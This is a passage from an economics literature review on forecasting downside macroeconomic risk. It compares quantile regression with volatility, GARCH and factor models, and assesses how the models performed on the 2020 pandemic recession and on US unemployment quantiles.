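Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also applied the two-step method of Adrian and colleagues out of sample from 1984 to 2019. No version gave a noticeable early signal of a recession. Around 2008, the one-quarter forecast of the mean fell sharply, but the variance rose a few quarters late. Movements in skewness and kurtosis had no clear connection with recessions. Adding the financial factor to a model that already had the global factor made almost no difference to forecasts one quarter ahead and improved them very slightly four quarters ahead.

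Amburgey and McCracken found that adding the NFCI to a model that used only past growth reduced the pinball loss at the 5th percentile by almost half. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues added purely financial information to a model that already summarized both activity and markets, and they scored the whole distribution instead of one quantile. The results seem to conflict, but both can be true if the NFCI summarizes the state of the economy well and other data provide much the same summary.

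### A search through individual predictors

Broad factors can hide a useful variable, so Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also tested 43 individual US predictors of growth one quarter ahead. Their method shrinks most coefficients almost to zero but leaves the strongest nearly unchanged. About a third of the predictors, including inventories, employment and housing permits, had a high probability of helping at least somewhat to predict mean growth.

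The gap between the yields on top-rated corporate bonds and government bonds was the only predictor with strong support for forecasting volatility. When this gap rises by one standard deviation, volatility rises by about 16%, although the true effect could be close to zero.

The results did not carry over to other countries. Apart from past growth, only the national stock index helped forecast the mean in more than half of the 13 countries, even by a lenient standard (a 50% range that excludes zero). For volatility, only the term spread met that standard in more than five countries. The distribution of growth was skewed in most countries. It leaned towards low growth in five of the 11 countries with usable estimates, including the United States and Germany, and towards high growth in the other six, including Australia and Italy. No predictor had an important effect on changes in skewness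 in more than a few countries.

A wide range of uncertainty does not show that a moment is constant. Only nine or so of the roughly 177 quarters of US data are in the lowest 5%, so an effect would have to be very large to be detected. The search was also incomplete, because the international data had no measure of corporate borrowing spreads and the models had no explicit interaction terms, such as the credit-boom indicator of Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues. The study is strong evidence that forecasters cannot yet use higher moments reliably, but weaker evidence that those moments are constant.

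### Credit spreads and leverage

Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl had already questioned whether financial conditions are useful as an early warning in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*. They distinguished prices, such as credit spreads, from quantities, such as leverage. Spreads were correlated with the lower tail of GDP growth but gave limited advance information about it. Non-financial leverage, the debt of households and ordinary firms, gave a leading signal of the lower quantile in the 2008 recession.

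The three economists presented the work at a central bank conference in 2019, where Constâncio (2019) discussed it in *Discussion of “Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability”*. He noted that in their out-of-sample results, the growth-at-risk method had little predictive power over four quarters and did not capture the 2008 recession. Plagborg-Møller (2019), in *Discussion*, pointed to their finding that the method's density forecasts were better because they were more precise in normal times, not in bad times. Adams and colleagues' results for unemployment have the same pattern.

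Leverage could give an earlier signal because debt builds up over years, whereas spreads tend to widen only once investors can see trouble. One recession is not much evidence for this, but Aikman, Bridges and colleagues provide more in *Credit Capital and Crises*, which uses quantile regressions for 16 advanced economies. They found that credit booms, property price booms and large current account deficits increased the downside risk to growth three to five years ahead, and that a better-capitalized banking system partly offset this. For the United States, the 5th percentile of growth three years ahead worsened before the financial crisis.

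Plagborg-Møller and colleagues found no robust role for credit, but they looked only one quarter ahead. High debt may make an economy fragile without indicating when a recession will start. They draw a similar distinction, arguing that limiting financial fragility can be worthwhile even if recessions are unpredictable, because it may reduce the damage they do.

### A falling mean and a rising variance

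The rival account explains the growth-at-risk pattern by offsetting movements in the mean and the variance, without any skewness. In a normal distribution, every quantile is

mean + z × standard deviation,

where z is −1.645 for the 5th percentile and +1.645 for the 95th. The table separates the effects of a lower mean and a higher standard deviation for an invented economy.

| Forecast distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance that GDP shrinks |
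|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5% |
| Only the mean falls | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Only the standard deviation rises | 2.5 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 6.4 | 15% |
| Both change | 1.0 | 2.4 | −2.9 | 4.9 | 34% |

When the mean falls by 1.5 points and the standard deviation rises by 0.9, the 5th percentile falls by about 3 points and the 95th hardly moves. In a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the higher standard deviation adds about 1.5 points to it and offsets the fall in the mean. A smaller rise in the standard deviation would lower the 95th percentile, and a larger one would raise it.

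The last column shows why the probability of a recession can depend mostly on the mean. The fall in the mean alone raises it from 5% to 25%, and the wider distribution adds another 9 points. The 5th percentile is more sensitive to the variance, so the two changes contribute about equally to its fall.

Every distribution in the table is symmetric, but mixing them can produce a skewed distribution. If the economy spends 80% of quarters in normal times and 20% in the conditions described by the bottom row, growth over the whole period has a skewness of about −0.5. Skewed historical data therefore do not imply that any individual forecast should be skewed.

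In *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020) argued that shifts in the mean and the variance can explain growth-at-risk, and tested this argument against quantile regression.

### VARs with stochastic volatility

Carriero and colleagues use quarterly US data on GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate and the NFCI. Their basic VAR forecasts each variable from the last four quarters of all five. Each shock is normal, and the logarithm of its variance follows

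log variance this quarter = a + b × log variance last quarter + noise.

One quarter ahead, this model's forecast distributions are symmetric, apart from small effects of uncertainty about the coefficients. A second version adds a common volatility factor that also enters the equations for the variables themselves, so a rise in uncertainty can lower growth while widening the distribution.

The basic VAR nevertheless reproduces the growth-at-risk pattern. From 1972 to 2018, its one-quarter-ahead estimate of expected shortfall varied 1.7 times as much as its estimate of average growth in the top 5% of outcomes. The ratio for quantile regression was 2.2. The VAR's estimated volatility of GDP growth has a correlation of −0.3 with growth, although the model does not require volatility to be high when growth is low.

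These are in-sample figures, and most of the asymmetry disappears in real-time forecasts from 1985 to 2018. In those forecasts, the one-quarter-ahead ratio was 1.1 for the VAR and 0.8 for quantile regression, so the quantile regression's upper tail moved more than its lower tail.

The table compares accuracy in the same real-time test. Each cell gives the average pinball loss and, in brackets, the share of outcomes beyond the forecast quantile, which should be 5%.

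| Forecast | Quantile regression | Basic VAR | VAR with common volatility factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 0.173 (4.5%) | 0.190 (1.5%) | 0.169 (1.5%) |
| 5th percentile of GDP growth, four quarters ahead | 0.189 (8.4%) | 0.166 (6.9%) | 0.170 (8.4%) |
| 95th percentile of the four-quarter change in unemployment | 0.113 (13.0%) | 0.123 (13.0%) | 0.124 (14.5%) |

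None of the differences in loss is statistically significant, but few quarters fall in the tail. Coverage results are clearer for one-quarter growth forecasts, where both VARs put the 5th percentile significantly too low. Rises in unemployment exceeded the 95th percentile forecast by each of the three methods more than twice as often as the intended 5%, but these departures are not significant.

Quantile regression was more sensitive to the choice of predictor. Carriero and colleagues replaced the NFCI with a measure of turbulence in the share prices of large financial firms and tested forecasts from 1972 to 2011. With this predictor, the quantile regression's lowest forecasts of expected shortfall were below −30% one quarter ahead and about −40% four quarters ahead, both hard to believe. The basic VAR's loss at the 5th percentile was about a third lower than the quantile regression's at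 both horizons, though only the one-quarter difference was significant.

Small changes in the data could also move the quantile regression's coefficients. When Carriero and colleagues extended Adrian and colleagues' sample by a few years, the NFCI coefficient at the 75th percentile went from about −1 to about 0.1. Bayesian shrinkage made the coefficients steadier but left the out-of-sample 5th percentile almost unchanged.

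### GARCH models

A GARCH model is a simpler way to let the variance change. In the most common version, GARCH(1,1), the variance depends on the latest shock and its own previous value:

variance next quarter = a + b × (this quarter's shock)² + c × this quarter's variance.

A large surprise in either direction widens the next forecast distribution, which then narrows gradually unless another large surprise occurs. In its basic form, the model has no separate noise in the variance and needs no financial data. If growth is also persistent, a bad surprise lowers the forecast mean and raises the variance, as in the bottom row of the example.

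Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared the out-of-sample forecasts of GARCH models and quantile regressions for 24 OECD countries. The quantile regressions used several recently proposed measures of downside risk, including the NFCI. The two approaches performed similarly, and GARCH(1,1) was more accurate if anything. This result seriously weakens the claim that forecasters need financial predictors and a separate regression for each quantile. But the volatility forecast from a GARCH model responds only after growth has differed from its predicted value, so the comparison does not suggest that GARCH gives earlier warnings.

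### One factor model for 116 variables

*Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong, August 2026) extended the mean-variance account to 116 monthly US series on real activity, prices and finance from 1973 to 2023. In the model, seven common factors drive the series, and each has its own changing volatility. Past volatility can affect the factors, past movements in the factors can affect volatility, and shocks to the two can be correlated.

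These links can produce skewed forecasts for a year ahead even if each monthly shock is normal. For example, suppose growth first rises or falls by one point with equal probability. A second, normal shock then has a standard deviation of one point after a rise and two after a fall. The total change averages zero, but its 5th percentile is −3.6 and its 95th is +2.5, because the second shock tends to be larger after a fall. The mean-variance account therefore does not imply symmetric forecasts at every horizon.

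In the estimates, real activity usually has a more volatile lower tail and becomes more uncertain when its mean falls, while inflation usually has a more volatile upper tail and becomes more uncertain when its mean rises. Differences in how strongly the variables respond to the seven factors explain 55% of the variation in their tail asymmetry. When Caldara and colleagues randomly reassigned each variable's responses among the factors, the figure fell to 31% on average.

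This result follows partly from the model's assumption that series-specific shocks are symmetric, which means only the common factors can create asymmetry. But census data that the model does not use offer some independent support. Industries with more volatile downside risk in their output also had more left-skewed rates of net job creation.

Caldara and colleagues compared the factor model's forecasts with those from quantile regressions, scoring each series with a CRPS that emphasizes its more relevant tail. The factor model did at least as well for 80 of the 116 series. For the 60 measures of real activity, the two methods were about equal, and few differences were significant. The factor model was better for 22 of the 24 inflation series, mostly by a significant margin, and for 26 of the 32 financial series.

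The model's coverage was also good for most activity and inflation series. The range around the estimated coverage included the intended 5% for 51 activity series in the lower tail and 17 inflation series in the upper tail. Where coverage was wrong for these series, the model overstated the risk. Coverage was worse for financial series three months ahead.

These comparisons are mostly in-sample, although an out-of-sample test of four series from 2007 to 2019 gave broadly similar rankings. The factor model also drew on all 116 series, while each quantile regression used only the variable's current value and the NFCI. The factor model's advantage for inflation may come from better predictors rather than a better way of modelling risk. A better forecast of the mean can also improve the tail-weighted CRPS.

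### The case for quantile regression

Linear quantile regression assumes that the chosen quantile is a linear function of the predictors, but it does not require specifying the shape of the distribution or how volatility evolves. A volatility model needs suitable equations for the mean and variance and a suitable distribution for the shocks. A mistake in any of these can misplace the 5th percentile, even if the model fits ordinary quarters well.

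Quantile regression also targets the tail directly, which may help explain its better coverage of growth one quarter ahead. It also did best in the upper tail of US unemployment in Botelho and colleagues' test, though the pandemic strongly affects that ranking. But targeting the tail directly means that few observations determine each estimate, whereas a volatility model uses the whole sample to estimate its tails.

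*Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* (2026) develops a quantile VAR whose coefficients change smoothly over time and applies it to US industrial production and corporate bond spreads from 1919 to 2025.

Some evidence also suggests that the mean and variance are not enough. Carriero and colleagues divided their VAR's errors by the estimated volatility, which should remove most of the asymmetry that comes from a changing variance. The skewness statistic was then 0.7 for GDP growth, far from significant, but 2.8 for unemployment, significant at the 1% level. Symmetric shocks may therefore be a reasonable approximation for growth but a poor one for unemployment.

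Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella do find that the skewness of growth changes over time. In *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, they estimate that the forecast distribution of US growth is skewed towards bad outcomes before and during recessions and towards good ones in expansions. Worsening financial conditions often precede the shift towards bad outcomes. Their finding conflicts with that of Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, who could not estimate such changes precisely. The two studies model skewness differently, and Delle Monache and colleagues allow for both permanent and temporary changes in the distribution.

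*Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023) compares models of this kind with quantile regression for GDP growth. The skewness models predicted as much risk as quantile regression during the financial crisis and gave slightly more accurate out-of-sample forecasts of downside risk over the whole sample. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) finds that forecast distributions were generally wider without skewness. In periods such as the 1970s, when the skewed model showed more upper-tail risk, the version without skewness also put much more probability on low outcomes.

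The distribution can also have more than one peak. In *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics* (2019), Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone estimated the joint distribution of US growth and financial conditions. They found that it was close to normal in ordinary times but developed extra peaks when financial conditions tightened sharply. Suppose growth next year will probably be near either 2% or −4%. A normal distribution with a mean of −1% would peak at −1%, which is an unlikely outcome. The skewed t-distribution used in growth-at-risk research has the same problem because it also has only one peak. Separate quantile regressions can capture the gap between the two likely outcomes, provided the forecaster does not then fit a skewed t-distribution to the results.

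Most of this evidence supports flexible distributions more than it supports quantile regression in particular. A forecaster who wants skewness can build it into a volatility model, as several of these studies do.

### What a mean-based model can describe

A forecast of the mean alone does not describe risk, but adding a distribution of errors around it can. If that distribution is constant, every quantile moves by the same amount as the mean. In the invented economy above, such a model would lower the 5th percentile by 1.5 points, half the correct fall, and would wrongly lower the 95th by the same amount. A model that also let the variance change would get both quantiles right.

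A constant-variance model is therefore too weak a benchmark for quantile regression, which may outperform it only because the variance changes. A volatility model with the same predictors and data is a stronger benchmark. In the comparisons for growth, quantile regression has no consistent advantage over volatility models. The case for quantile regression is stronger for unemployment, where some skewness remains after allowing for changes in volatility, but even there the VARs forecast the upper tail about as well.

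A standard volatility model is still less safe than quantile regression after an extreme month. It lacks the protection that pinball loss gives against extreme outcomes, and it can treat a single enormous shock as the start of a long volatile period. Researchers modified these models for the pandemic for this reason.

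## Did the models see the 2020 recession coming?

The growth-at-risk models run on 2020 data showed no sign of the recession before late February. Their lower quantiles fell in March and April, but usually too little or too late. In July, when the US economy was already recovering, one model's measure of downside risk jumped to an implausible level.

### January and February 2020

Caldara, Scotti and Zhong (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk during COVID-19*, ran a VAR with stochastic volatility on the data available at three dates in 2020. The model uses US GDP growth and corporate credit spreads to forecast average GDP growth over the next year. On 30 January, with GDP data up to the end of 2019, the median forecast was 2.9% and the expected shortfall was −1.3%. Two weeks later, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was 2%.

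Growth averaged about −2.4% over the four quarters of 2020, only a percentage point below the expected shortfall. The small gap makes the forecast look better than it was, because the collapse in the second quarter and the rebound in the third largely cancel out in an annual average. A one-year forecast could therefore miss by a few points in a year when quarterly forecasts missed by 30.

Forecasts for the first quarter itself gave no warning at this stage either. *Nowcasting Tail Risk to Economic Activity at a Weekly Frequency* (Marcellino, Clark and Carriero, 2021) estimated the 10th percentile of US growth every week, and the estimates were above zero in the early weeks of the quarter. *High-Frequency Monitoring of Growth-at-Risk* (Ferrara, Mogliani and Sahuc, 2021) found almost no change in the forecast distribution for the euro area between 24 January and 26 February.

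These models rely heavily on financial data, and investors had barely reacted. Until late February, the signs of damage in Europe were mostly anecdotes about broken supply chains and weaker demand from China. Official forecasters did no better. Between March and June, the ECB cut its projection for euro area growth in 2020 from 0.8% to −8.7%.

### Daily estimates for the euro area

A standard growth-at-risk model reacts slowly because it uses quarterly averages of financial conditions, often from the previous quarter. Ferrara and colleagues instead relate the 10th percentile of the current quarter's growth to the last 60 daily values of a financial index. They weight these values with a smooth curve, as Chuliá and colleagues do in their unemployment nowcasts. The other predictors are the previous quarter's growth and a monthly survey of purchasing managers, which tracks whether business is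 improving or worsening.

They run the model once with an index of stress across financial markets and once with an index of broader financial conditions, then average the results. The version that has recently forecast the left tail better gets more weight.

From 2010 to 2019, the quantile model's forecasts from the last 20 working days of a quarter had a pinball loss at the 10th percentile 36% to 40% lower than those of a model that used only past growth. For forecasts made 40 or 60 working days before the end of the quarter, the loss was about 12% lower. A mean-based model with the same daily data did about as well at this quantile. The quantile model's 10th percentile also fell during the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. It was between 0 and −0.5% in the first half of 2011, began to drop rapidly in July and reached −1.2% in the fourth quarter, when the recession started.

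The forecast 10th percentile of GDP growth first fell clearly on 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It dropped again at the end of the month and reached −6% at the end of April. GDP shrank by 3.8% in the first quarter and 12.1% in the second (quarterly changes, not annual rates). Second-quarter growth was therefore about six percentage points below the end-of-April forecast, which it should have had only a 10% chance of falling below.

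Even the −6% depended on data that arrived after the recession had begun. The decline in April came from the survey and, on 30 April, from the first estimate of first-quarter GDP. The usual growth-at-risk model doesn't include the survey, which Ferrara and colleagues added at a referee's suggestion. With only financial predictors, the forecast would probably have moved less.

They attribute the gap to the nature of the shock, which combined lost supply, lost demand and uncertainty, while central banks kept the financial part small. This is a problem for financial predictors because when a central bank calms the markets, it also weakens the signal, even if shops and factories are still closed.

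The daily estimates were still much more informative than EuroCoin, a monthly indicator of euro area growth based mainly on macroeconomic data, which never fell below −0.64%. EuroCoin smooths out short-lived movements by design, so it is easy to beat. But Battistini, de Bondt and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing short-term economic developments in times of COVID-19* that standard short-term forecasting models also failed to capture the extent of the contraction.

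### Weekly estimates for the United States

Marcellino and colleagues, who also ran the comparison of VARs with quantile regression, produce 15 estimates for each quarter, from its first full week until just before the official GDP figure is released. Their main set of predictors has six measures of activity (including employment, retail sales and new unemployment claims) and four financial measures (including the NFCI and stock returns).

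The forecasts come from three methods: a regression with stochastic volatility, a Bayesian quantile regression, and a quantile regression that first condenses the predictors into one factor. The table gives the range of the 10th percentile across methods. Growth is measured as an annualized log change, so the official −31.4% for the second quarter becomes −37.7% and the official 33.4% for the third becomes 28.8%.

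| Quarter of 2020 | Week of the estimate | 10th percentile | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | −15.3 to −6.6 | −37.7 |
| Third | 3 | −19.6 to −0.8 | +28.8 |
| Third | 11 | −3.2 to +1.4 | +28.8 |
| Fourth | 7 | −2.1 to +0.1 | +4.2 |

For the first quarter, most of the estimates turned sharply negative only in week 12, near the end of March, about four weeks after stock prices began to fall. All ended up below actual growth. For the second quarter, the estimates were already very low in early April and fell much further in early May, when the first monthly data for April arrived. The last few estimates, especially from the two quantile methods, were close to the actual figure, but by then the quarter was ending or over. The models could estimate the size of the collapse before the official GDP release, but they had not predicted it in advance.

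The point forecasts also failed to predict the third-quarter rebound. Growth was far above the 10th percentile, which does not count as a miss for that quantile. Marcellino and colleagues note that most weekly and monthly data cover goods, whereas the pandemic mainly hit services.

The benchmark for the three methods is a stochastic-volatility model that uses only past growth. Its average pinball loss at the 10th percentile was more than 11 in 2020, compared with about 0.4 from 1985 to 2019. In week 11 of the quarter, the three methods' losses were 23% to 24% lower than the benchmark's before the pandemic and 77% to 80% lower in 2020. Current data were therefore unusually valuable in 2020, though the 2020 comparison covers only four quarters and the second quarter probably dominates it.

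Quantile regression had no clear advantage over the volatility model in either period. But for 2020, Marcellino and colleagues added a component for short-lived outliers to the volatility model. Without it, the estimated volatility rose to four or five times its level two years earlier, and the 10th percentile for the fourth quarter was considerably lower.

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino's *Nowcasting Tail Risks to Economic Activity with Many Indicators* (May 2020), the first version of the study, reports less favourable results. Its first-quarter estimates fell week by week, but most stayed above the first official GDP figure. These estimates were for the 5th percentile, while the 2021 ones were for the 10th. The 5th percentile should be lower, so the change does not explain the better result in 2021. Estimates from one other method, a quantile regression with smoothly weighted weekly data,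 were too low.

Between the two versions, the economists revised their methods and some of the predictors. For example, they switched from quarterly stock returns to four-week returns. The later version uses real-time data, but the choice of model may still have benefited from hindsight.

### Timing and severity

*Forecasting macroeconomic risk in real time*, an ECB working paper by De Santis and Van der Veken (2020), applies quantile regressions and a skewed t-distribution to real-time data. It finds that financial variables helped forecast both the mean and the shape of the growth distribution in the 2007–09 recession. It argues that when a recession comes from an unforeseen shock, as in 2020, these variables can still give policymakers timely warnings about its severity, because downside risk increases with financial stress and corporate spreads. *Nowcasting recession risk* likewise argues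 that financial conditions help distinguish downturns from expansions as they unfold.

The evidence from 2020 supports the claim about timing better than the claim about severity. The 10th percentile of forecast euro area GDP growth began to fall as governments introduced lockdowns, months before the second-quarter GDP figure was published, but it fell only about half as far as GDP eventually did. Ng's common factors may explain the shortfall. In March 2020, the US financial factor was near its 2008 level, while the real activity factor was far outside its historical range. A model that predicts lost output from financial stress, based on their historical relationship, would have indicated a serious downturn like that of 2008, but one far milder than what occurred.

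### A model that overreacted

The VAR of Caldara, Scotti and Zhong reacted too little in April and far too much in July. The table compares its one-year forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters and with a counterfactual the economists constructed afterwards. All figures are percentages.

| Date of the data | Latest quarter of GDP | Model median | Survey median | Expected shortfall, original | Expected shortfall, counterfactual |
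|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | 2019 Q4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | −1.3 | – |
| 29 April 2020 | 2020 Q1 | 1.6 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −11.5 |
| 30 July 2020 | 2020 Q2 | −2.5 | 8.4 | −27.0 | +0.3 |

By April, professional forecasters knew that much of the economy had closed, but the model's GDP data ended in March. By July, the forecasters expected a strong recovery, while the model's newest data showed the second-quarter collapse. The model's expected shortfall implied that, in the bad tail, output would shrink at an average rate of 27% over the following year. GDP instead grew by about 12%.

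The model produced this forecast because the ordinary relationship between growth and credit spreads could not account for such a large fall in GDP, so the model attributed much of the fall to a jump in volatility. Since volatility is persistent in the model, the forecast distribution stayed extremely wide for several quarters. The problem came mainly from using the extreme observation as an input rather than from re-estimating the model, because the 2020 data hardly changed most of the coefficients.

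The counterfactual changes the shocks but not the model. Caldara, Scotti and Zhong first add a one-off business-cycle shock to the April and July forecasts, sized to move the median to the survey's figure. As a check, they compare the resulting credit-spread forecasts with the survey and find them within 0.3 points in April and 0.5 points in July. Then, for July only, they keep the main business-cycle and financial shocks but remove the remaining jump in volatility. They justify this as a judgement call, arguing that news about vaccines and social-distancing rules had reduced uncertainty in ways the model could not capture.

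These changes move the peak in downside risk from July to April. The average outcome in the upper tail rises from 1.5% in April to 24.6% in July, so the July distribution is still wide, but mainly because the recovery might be very fast.

The counterfactual forecasts are more believable than the original ones, and they suggest that professional forecasters had useful information that was missing from quarterly data on growth and spreads. They are not evidence that the model could have made such forecasts in real time, because the median comes from the survey and the economists chose which shocks to remove after a year had passed, when they knew how the recovery had gone.

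### A switch between normal and bad regimes

Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Growth-at-Risk*, model tail risk as the danger that the economy will switch from a normal regime to a bad one. They summarize monthly US data with a financial factor, which rises with stress, and a macroeconomic factor, which rises with activity. The estimated probability of moving from the normal to the bad regime in a given month is

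1 / (1 + exp(2.69 − 0.23 × financial factor + 0.25 × macroeconomic factor)).

This is about 6% when both factors are zero, and 22% when the financial factor is 3 and the macroeconomic factor is −3. When both factors are zero, average growth over the next year is about 1.6 points lower in the bad regime than in the normal one. The standard deviation of the shocks is also four times as large in the bad regime. Uncertainty about the regime therefore adds a long lower tail to the forecast.

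The model did not detect the switch in 2020. Because the outcome is growth over the next 12 months, the estimation data ended with the forecasts made in May 2019. For April 2020, the economists assumed the economy was in the bad regime and used that regime's coefficients. Financial conditions had already stabilized, but the drop in activity was so large that it pushed the forecast distribution well into negative growth. The following 12 months contained most of the rebound, so the centre of that distribution was far too low.

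Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge large errors in their median forecasts but argue that the model characterized downside risk correctly. They say a policymaker may need to act on an elevated risk even if the point forecast is inaccurate. This is reasonable up to a point, since a much longer slump was possible in April 2020. But one could defend almost any warning this way, because a disaster that fails to happen does not prove that the risk was low. To show that the model measures risk well, they would need a long record of forecast scores that includes its false alarms.

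### Eighteen countries

Kobayashi and colleagues tested quantile forecasts of GDP growth in 18 countries, including the United States, Japan, India and South Africa, from 2010 to the third quarter of 2023. They started with four models. Three are linear quantile regressions that treat each country separately. Their coefficients drift over time, and their predictors include share prices, exchange rates and interest rates. The fourth combines regression trees, which can capture nonlinear relationships, with a factor common to all countries.

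They then combined the four models' quantile forecasts in two ways, both using weights that change over time. One method sets the weights for each country separately. The other lets the weights in different countries depend on shared factors, so a change in one model's reliability across many countries affects its weight everywhere.

The scores below are the total CRPS up to 2023 divided by the tree model's total. Lower is better.

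| Forecast | 18 countries, one quarter ahead | 18 countries, four quarters ahead | United States, one quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination with shared factors | 0.925 | 0.757 | 0.999 |
| Combination for each country separately | 1.030 | 0.897 | 1.156 |
| Best of the three linear models | 1.034 | 0.796 | 1.205 |
| Tree model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the models' forecasts worsened suddenly in 2020. The linear models had beaten the tree model one quarter ahead for most of the 2010s, but the pandemic reversed that ranking. The country-by-country combination had been second best for most of the period before 2020 and then fell behind some of the models it combined. The combination with shared factors kept the best overall score throughout. One quarter ahead, it had the best score in 15 of the 18 countries, all but Korea, New Zealand and Norway. After the shock, it shifted weight towards the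 tree model in the upper tail, at least in the United States and Japan, the two countries whose weights Kobayashi and colleagues describe in detail.

The 24% improvement four quarters ahead overstates the gains because it is relative to a tree model that did badly at that horizon. The improvement over the best linear model is only 5%. For the United States, sharing information across countries gave almost exactly the same score as the tree model alone.

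The test also uses information that a forecaster in 2020 would not have had. The data are not real-time vintages, and the equations as written use share prices, inflation and interest rates from the same quarter as the growth being predicted. Even so, every model's performance deteriorated in 2020. The combination with shared factors was more resilient after the shock but gave no advance warning.

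### Does a shock from outside the economy count against a model?

The models could not have predicted a new virus from 2019 economic data. Even with an accurate 5th percentile forecast, outcomes should fall below it about 5% of the time, and they can fall below it by any amount. One terrible quarter is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

A rare disaster should barely change a quantile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose quarterly growth, at an annual rate, is normally distributed with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of two points. Its 5th percentile is −1.3% and its expected shortfall is −2.1%. Now add a once-in-a-century pandemic, with a 0.25% chance each quarter of growth of −31%. The 5th percentile falls by less than 0.1 points, but the expected shortfall falls to −3.6%. In January 2020, a forecaster who knew the exact probability of a pandemic would have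 published almost the same growth-at-risk figure as one who ignored the possibility. Missing the pandemic is a more serious failure for a measure of the tail's severity, such as expected shortfall, or for a density forecast that gives such a collapse almost no probability.

The defence is weaker once news of the shock is public. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) puts error bands around the IMF's point forecasts and compares them with bands from an autoregression and a Bayesian VAR. For 2020 to 2023, the three methods had similar interval scores in their autumn forecasts of the next year's growth. The score penalizes wide bands and outcomes that fall outside them. For the 80% bands, it was 22.1 with the IMF forecasts and about 23.7 with each model.

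When the forecasts were made in the spring of the target year, the score was 6.5 with the IMF forecasts, 12.0 with the autoregression and 10.2 with the VAR. The IMF forecasts probably scored better because the IMF's economists knew about the lockdowns by April 2020, while the lockdowns could affect the models' forecasts only after they showed up in the data. The IMF-based 80% bands were still too narrow, containing only 56% of outcomes in the spring forecasts and 36% in the autumn ones.

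The January forecast is little reason to fault a model that conditions only on growth and financial conditions. By April, relying on that model alone was a mistake because better information was available. By July, the pandemic was no longer a surprise, and the two-variable VAR's forecast failed because of how the model processed the data.

Calling a shock external can also excuse too many forecasting failures. Oil embargoes, wars and terrorist attacks come from outside most forecasting models too, and the historical data used to estimate growth-at-risk include their effects.

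## Did unemployment quantiles stay stable and informative after the shock?

The July 2020 growth forecast failed because one extreme quarter distorted a model that had worked tolerably well before. Chi and colleagues report much better results for monthly US unemployment. Their upper quantiles beat a constant forecast from 2000 onwards, and forecasts fitted by pinball loss stayed plausible after the outbreak, while those fitted by squared loss became erratic. The evidence for the first finding is fairly good, although the scores seem to omit April 2020. The second finding relies on a single chart, and the two kinds of forecast in it may differ in more than their loss function.

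### How the test works

Chi and colleagues forecast the change in the unemployment rate one month ahead. They use 130 monthly series on output, jobs, housing, prices, money, credit and financial markets. The data start in February 1960 and end in either January or December 2024, as the paper gives both dates. They fit seven quantiles separately, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

Chi and colleagues' main model is a small neural network. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, leaves the sum unchanged if it is positive and multiplies it by 0, 0.5 or 1 if it is negative. A final layer combines the results into one forecast. The network has at most two hidden layers of two, four or eight units. With no hidden layers, it reduces to linear quantile regression with a ridge penalty. A multiplier of 1 also makes the network linear, which they use to check whether nonlinearity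 helps.

The first forecast uses data up to January 1980 to predict February 1980. The economists then add a month of data, re-estimate the weights and forecast again. They choose the penalty and network shape that gave the lowest pinball loss in the validation period, 1980 to 1999. In the test period, which starts in 2000, they keep these settings fixed but still re-estimate the weights every month.

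The test forecasts are out of sample but do not use real-time data. Chi and colleagues use revised figures and assume that every series for a given month is available at the same time. In practice, the March figures arrive throughout April, so a forecaster in 2020 could not have run the full model for April until that month was nearly over.

### Measuring how much a forecast moves

A large network with a strong penalty can behave much like a small one with a weak penalty, which makes the settings hard to compare. Chi and colleagues summarize each combination in one number:

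complexity = variance of the model's fitted forecasts / variance of the unpenalized model's fitted forecasts,

with both variances calculated on the data up to January 1980. A constant forecast has a complexity of 0, and a model with no penalty has a complexity of 1. Suppose the unpenalized 95th percentile has a standard deviation of 0.3 points over those years and the penalized one has a standard deviation of 0.1. The complexity is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.1.

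For each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they take the combination of settings that comes closest, then pick the value with the lowest validation loss. The chosen value for the network is 0.1 at both the median and the 95th percentile. For the linear model, it is 0.2 at the 95th percentile.

These values are low. Forecasts with a complexity of 0.1 typically move about a third as much as unpenalized ones, since √0.1 is about 0.32. Much of their stability was therefore built in before the test began, long before the pandemic.

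### Gains over a constant forecast

The table compares the models with an unconditional quantile that Chi and colleagues re-estimate every month. It covers the test period and uses the complexity chosen in validation for each quantile. A negative change means a lower loss than the unconditional quantile's, and standard errors are in brackets. The losses are in normalized units and divided by τ(1 − τ), so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

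| Quantile | Loss of the constant | Change with the network | Change with the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 80.7 | −0.1 (0.1) | −6.0 (4.4) |
| 25th | 54.4 | −1.0 (1.8) | −1.0 (2.5) |
| 75th | 61.6 | −7.3 (5.6) | −7.7 (5.5) |
| 90th | 79.6 | −19.9 (10.7) | −17.1 (11.0) |
| 95th | 95.6 | −16.6 (7.8) | −27.0 (12.2) |

At the 95th percentile, the network reduced the loss by 17% and the linear model by 28%. Both gains are a little more than twice their standard errors. The gains at the 90th percentile are similar in size but less certain. At the 5th percentile, neither model's gain is distinguishable from zero. The predictors therefore help forecast large rises in unemployment but provide little or no information about large falls, which is consistent with the earlier studies of unemployment-at-risk.

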